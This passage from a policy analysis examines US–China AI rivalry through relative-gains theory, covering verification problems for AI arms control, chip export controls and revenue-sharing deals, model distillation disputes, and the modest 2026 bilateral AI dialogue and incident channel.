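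Four years is a long time in AI. But if each state loses 0.6 a year without an agreement, the expected delay at a 10 per cent discount rate falls from two years to one. Agreements that prevent serious shared losses should therefore be quicker to negotiate than agreements that only make both sides richer. The model also has outcomes in which one side gives way immediately, so these delays are not inevitable.

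Governments have often delayed agreements because they expected their bargaining position to improve. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output forever. He thought America's greater potential gave it maximum bargaining power, which it should not give up without getting much in return. An American official who expects export controls to widen America's lead in AI could reason similarly today. So could a Chinese official who expects China to catch up, and then both would wait for better terms.

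A credible deadline can help negotiators reach an agreement. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. A short-term agreement should also be easier to conclude, because its terms matter less.

In Fearon's model, the side with the worse terms has more reason to cheat, which is another reason to prefer an even split. Suppose a state can gain 2 units a year by cheating until the other side notices, after which both lose 0.1 a year forever. At a 10 per cent discount rate, a state that gets half the joint gain stays honest only if the other side would catch it within about 3.4 years. For a state that gets a fifth, the limit is about 1.5 years. Equal terms can therefore partly make up for slow detection.

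### Inspections that reveal too much

During the Cold War, arms agreements between the superpowers depended heavily on what each side could observe of the other. Soviet leaders resisted inspections because they expected the inspectors to spy. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman assured Nikita Khrushchev that they wouldn't, Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space needed no inspectors on the ground, and satellites later let both sides monitor limits on missiles.

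Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether its computers are planning delivery routes or air strikes. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control agreements. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so to tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. But AI is part of so many industries and weapons that such an inspection could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Inspections of a nuclear power station, by contrast, reveal little about a country's tanks or software companies.

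A secure nuclear deterrent might make a government less afraid of revealing some military weaknesses, since its rival still could not conquer it. But the deterrent would not protect a company whose methods had leaked to a competitor.

But inspectors may not need to see everything. Brundage pointed out that a chip can perform only so many calculations a second. If inspectors know where the advanced chips are, they can ask each country to account for what the chips have been doing and try to reduce the amount of unexplained computing. This could help verify limits on the largest training projects, but it would not reveal what a finished model was for. Small amounts of unexplained computing also become more worrying as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

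Vaynman and Volpe would rather make military uses of AI easier to recognise than try to control AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or keep auditable records. Outsiders would have to follow these rules to obtain advanced military AI from members. They compare the cartel to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

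Governments have separated civilian and military technology before, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into underground silos hardened against attack, while space agencies still launched their rockets from above ground, so observers could tell the two apart.

Companies might cooperate because governments are large customers and exclusion from markets is expensive. Vaynman and Volpe note that the American chemical industry faced losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of the markets covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had good reason to accept the treaty's rules. A cartel might also ease the relative-gains problem, since the United States and China would both gain on countries outside it. This fits Snidal's finding that the number of states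 affects how much relative gains matter.

The plan's weakness is that a watermark identifies only the systems that carry it. A government could hide an unmarked military system among civilian ones, and inspectors would again have to search everything to find it. Vaynman and Volpe accept that a cartel could work only if secret cheating brought no large or lasting advantage and nobody could use a lead in AGI to eliminate its rivals. Secure deterrence makes it much less likely that anyone could do so. They also say that the rules must not expose company information that would weaken the participants, and deterrence does not help with that.

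## What do US and Chinese AI policies show about the two governments' priorities?

Since 2022 the United States has cut China off from its best AI chips, allowed sales of weaker ones in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then tightened its rules again. China condemned the restrictions and later discouraged its own companies from buying some of the chips that the United States allowed. Over the same years the two governments agreed on a few modest steps to make AI less dangerous.

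Three motives could explain this record. A government may fear that its rival would use its gains in a war. It may fear economic loss, such as losing an industry or becoming dependent on the rival. Or it may simply want revenue, jobs and safety for its own country, whatever the rival gets. These motives lead to different predictions:

| | Fear of war | Fear of economic loss | Absolute gains only |
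|---|---|---|---|
| What the government restricts | anything that helps the rival's forces, even if it earns the rival little | anything that helps the rival lead an industry or gain leverage | only what would reduce its own income or safety |
| What happens if the rival pays more | little changes | it may sell, if the price covers the expected loss | it sells |
| How it treats allies that compete with it | leniently | almost as strictly as the rival | according to what they pay |
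| What happens if its own deterrent becomes more secure | it relaxes, except over limited wars and threats to the deterrent | nothing | nothing |

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

For years, American officials had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said advanced chips were so fundamental to other technologies that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

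Under the old approach, China could improve as long as America improved too, but Sullivan's approach counts any Chinese progress that narrows the lead as a loss. A senior official is unlikely to state a preference for relative gains much more directly. But Sullivan's reason for wanting the lead is unclear from the speech, because he described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as technologies that would strengthen a country in every area, and did not separate military strength from prosperity.

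The following April, Sullivan called the controls narrowly tailored and denied they were a technology blockade. That month the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, said the controls were not meant to win an economic advantage and that Washington would keep them even where they hurt American economic interests. These denials are weak evidence of Washington's motives, because trade rules make an exception for national security but not for holding back a competitor, so officials have good reason to present any control as a security measure.

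The US export controls of 7 October 2022 covered advanced chips, the machines that make them, and help that Americans gave to China's most advanced chip factories. The Commerce Department argued that China could use the chips to design weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The rules applied to civilian buyers too, because a chip in a company's data centre could also do military work.

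The export rules were milder than Sullivan's speech. They covered a chip only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering China the A800, which was as powerful as its banned A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. Washington closed that loophole a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. If Washington had put the size of its lead above everything else, it would have banned far more from the start.

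### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

President Trump at first restricted chip sales to China more tightly than Biden had. In April 2025 his administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale there. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. In December Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue.

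These fees are hard to reconcile with a serious fear of war. In the earlier example of a war that does little damage, the chip deal left A with at most 97 of the 100 units it started with. A fee of 1 unit would raise that to 98, and A would still refuse. A fee can change the decision only when the danger is already small. Suppose instead that the chips would shift a dispute worth 60 units by 6 percentage points in China's favor. The United States would lose 3.6 units in the dispute and gain 3 from the sale, so it would refuse, but a fee of 1 unit would make the sale worthwhile.

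Revenue can't have been the only motive either. Trump held back Nvidia's best chips, for which Chinese companies would surely have paid more. In January 2026 the Commerce Department capped sales of chips like the H200 to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The cap helps preserve an American lead. It also helps American customers get enough chips, which they would want even if China were not a rival.

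Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a different reason in July 2025. He wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would become "addicted to the American technology stack". If China relied on American chips, it would be easier to pressure and slower to build its own industry. By this reasoning, a government that cares strongly about relative gains might still choose to sell. American officials linked the July reversal to China's release of rare-earth magnets, so the administration may also have been yielding to economic coercion.

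### Tightening again in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published 132 pages of new restrictions. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that they are meant to stop companies from China and other countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in data centres abroad. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, because Lutnick judged that there was an unusually high risk of chips being diverted from these countries.

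That aim covers both a Chinese company training a shopping assistant and one training a system to plan air strikes. It fits fear of war if officials think they can't tell the two apart, and fear of economic loss if they want China to have fewer good models of any kind. It does not fit Lutnick's hope of making Chinese developers dependent, since renting out chips preserves leverage that selling them gives up. However, Washington might struggle to make a Malaysian operator cut off a Chinese customer.

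Domestic politics also mattered. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal, which saw the rule as a sign that a scandal at Nvidia was influencing the administration. Jensen Huang had just stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his ties to a business associate at Megaspeed, a Chinese company. Some Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought may have ended up in China. But the Journal called the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may explain its timing better than its content.

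Washington still allows some AI chip sales to China. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that China could buy the H200 under licence, but nothing better. He said that the United States wanted to "de-risk" its trade with China without ending it. He also described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were using online. Selling China the second-best chip but not the best resembles the capped trade that Powell's argument supports, in which a state lets its rival gain until the gain becomes dangerous. However, officials may have reached this policy by compromise. Bessent had publicly acknowledged differences between his department and Lutnick's over chip restrictions, though he later played those differences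 down.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Washington also objects to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

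Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute resembles the 3-and-6 chip deal, because the American company may collect fees for answering the questions while the Chinese company gets a better model. A government that cared only about absolute gains could still object, because the cheaper copy may later take the American company's customers, but it would object just as strongly to a British or French company doing the same. The agencies named only Chinese companies, which suggests that they were worried about China as a rival as well as about lost sales. But security agencies would have been looking mainly at China anyway.

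### How far behind is China?

Chinese models now seem close behind American ones. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmark tests. The gap had been about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year.

Such percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. If the best American model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly and a Chinese model scores 3 per cent lower, the Chinese model gets about 92 per cent right but makes nearly 8 mistakes for every 5 the American model makes. American laboratories also have stronger models they have not released, so the full gap is probably larger.

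The gap in chips seems to be much wider. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an interest in saying so. Washington has good reason to concentrate on chips, because it still has a large lead to protect and the country with more chips can run more copies of its models.

If Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in models, such a small gap in test scores is a poor result. But the gap might have been even smaller without the controls, and nobody can know. The controls could still have made sense for a government that mainly feared war, because it may care more about how much computing power China's armed forces can use than about test scores.

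### What Beijing tells foreigners and its own officials

Chinese diplomats describe AI as something everyone can gain from. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. On 16 November 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about an AI supply-chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine countries. Spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed circles, according to the Chinese news agency report *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026).

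These statements are about absolute gains, but they also suit a country trying to catch up. If every country could buy the best chips, China would benefit more than the United States, which already has them. A Chinese government with a high k would therefore have as much reason to make these statements as one with a k of zero.

Xi's statements to Chinese officials are better evidence, because they guide how officials spend money. In 2018 he told the country's leading scientists that China could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them, and that it had to control them to guarantee its economic security and defence. At an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the party's leading body, he called for self-reliance in AI and breakthroughs in advanced chips and basic software. That October, in its proposals for the next five-year plan, the party called for "extraordinary measures"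 in chips and several other fields.

In his 2018 speech, Xi linked economic security with defence, much as Sullivan did. China had experienced economic coercion directly a month earlier, when Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that depended on American parts and nearly collapsed without them. But China's effort to catch up was not only a response to American pressure. Its push for self-reliance is older than the ZTE case, and the government's 2017 AI plan already aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

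Chinese scholars give more weight to military fears than the diplomats do. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, describes the contest for military AI as zero-sum. He argues that better reconnaissance and strike systems might tempt the stronger side to try to destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, so he does not take secure deterrence for granted. He also argues that each government hopes new technology will change the balance in its favor, whereas Grieco's defensive positionalists would only defend their positions. Yet he thinks both governments have reason to cooperate against accidents and loss of control.

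Another Chinese expert, Teng, told China Daily that the two countries could limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state groups. "Cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection," he said. This directly addresses a worry about relative gains, since a country can protect itself without giving its rival anything. China Daily is a state newspaper, so neither the argument nor the choice of expert is independent of the government.

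### Chips that China was slow to buy

China's reluctance to buy American chips is more surprising than its statements. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips could be secretly tracked or shut down. American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had a hidden off switch, but Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying them. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s for several large technology companies, yet Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" that November.

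Grieco's formula doesn't explain Beijing's reluctance to buy US chips, because it implies that concern about the gap should make Beijing more eager to buy. The formula leaves out later effects. Suppose China gains 6 units from the chips, but the purchase takes orders away from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers and sets back their growth by 8 units. China then loses 2 units overall and has reason to refuse even if it doesn't care about the gap (k = 0). A risk that Washington will cut off supplies adds to the loss.

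The same choice could therefore come from fear of dependence or from a wish to build a profitable industry. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. But buyers may have had simpler reasons not to buy the H200. It was no longer new in 2026, the American conditions raised its price, and companies could rent better chips abroad, at least until the November restrictions.

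### Agreements that cost little

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI, in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no substantive agreement in the public record. That November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which also called for caution in developing military AI. The statement didn't provide for inspections or define human control. Neither government had to give anything up, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to decide on a nuclear strike.

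Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that China wanted to gain time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. American supporters of the talks also had competitive motives. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former officials who said that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government may therefore join cooperative talks partly to improve its relative position.

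The leaders' next summit, in Washington in late September, created a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits | risks and benefits |
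| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incidents | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement kept the usual one. The name matters less than how the channel would work, which neither government explained. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Requiring a laboratory to explain how its system had escaped control might reveal valuable methods, while a warning alone would reveal very little.

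The governments also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry stressed the central role of the United Nations (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). This looks like a distributional conflict over who should write the rules. China can expect more support at the United Nations, where most members are developing countries, than in a group that Washington leads.

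Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Reuters later reported a narrower result. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Reuters did not report any exchange of testing methods.

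Xinhua's account of the meeting (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*) was even vaguer. It reported Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, but did not report a military agreement. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. If one officer's order to launch a thousand autonomous drones counts as human involvement, the commitment would hardly restrain either army.

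So far, the two governments have formally agreed only on AI measures that leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. Their trade talks follow a similar pattern. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), from the Associated Press, says the planned tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods mostly cover non-sensitive items such as farm products and holiday decorations. Chip sales affect the gap, but Washington can withdraw the licences that allow them.

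A concern for relative gains would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. Governments usually begin with easy agreements, and an incident channel needs no inspectors. A better test is an agreement that would require real effort without changing the gap between the two countries, such as requiring laboratories in both to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If relative gains were the only obstacle, the two governments should have been able to agree on this, yet they announced no such agreement at the 2026 summits. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but matching rules for both countries need not threaten that lead. Besides fear of China, dislike of regulation, doubts about verification and a lack of time probably help explain why there was no agreement.

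### What would tell the motives apart?

Motives are hard to infer from these policies because the same chips can raise a country's income, bargaining power and military strength. Two officials may support the same export control, one out of concern for Taiwan's security and the other out of concern about future competitors to Nvidia, without agreeing on which reason is better.

Internal documents would help show each government's priorities. Before Trump approved H200 sales to China, officials may have estimated how much the chips would speed up Chinese weapons design, how many customers Huawei would lose, or how much money the government would collect. The estimate that changed the decision would be better evidence of US priorities than any speech. In Beijing, the most useful records would be the instructions to customs officers and large technology companies about American chips. Beijing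 was mainly protecting an industry if it told companies to buy American chips wherever Chinese ones were too weak, but it mainly feared dependence if it told them to avoid American chips even when that meant worse models.

Governments usually keep records of their reasoning secret for decades, but some of their policy choices already offer evidence of their priorities. Washington has let friendly countries such as Japan and the United Arab Emirates buy chips that it denies to China. This fits a fear of war better than a general fear of economic competition, which would also have made Washington wary of Japan, as it was in the 1980s.

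Future US choices could reveal more about Washington's priorities. If inspectors could prove that a Chinese hospital network used rented American chips only to read scans, a government that mainly feared war should allow the rental, but one that wanted to hold back China's AI companies might still refuse if the contract helped them. Washington's response would also be informative if China offered it half the revenue from Nvidia's best chips, instead of a quarter of the revenue from the H200. If Washington refused at any price, it would be hard to argue that money was its only goal.

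China would face a similar test if Washington offered the H200 with a reliable guarantee of supply and proof that nobody could switch it off remotely. If Chinese companies then placed large orders, that would probably mean fear of being cut off had held them back. If Beijing still told them to buy from Huawei, it would more likely be trying to build its own chip industry.
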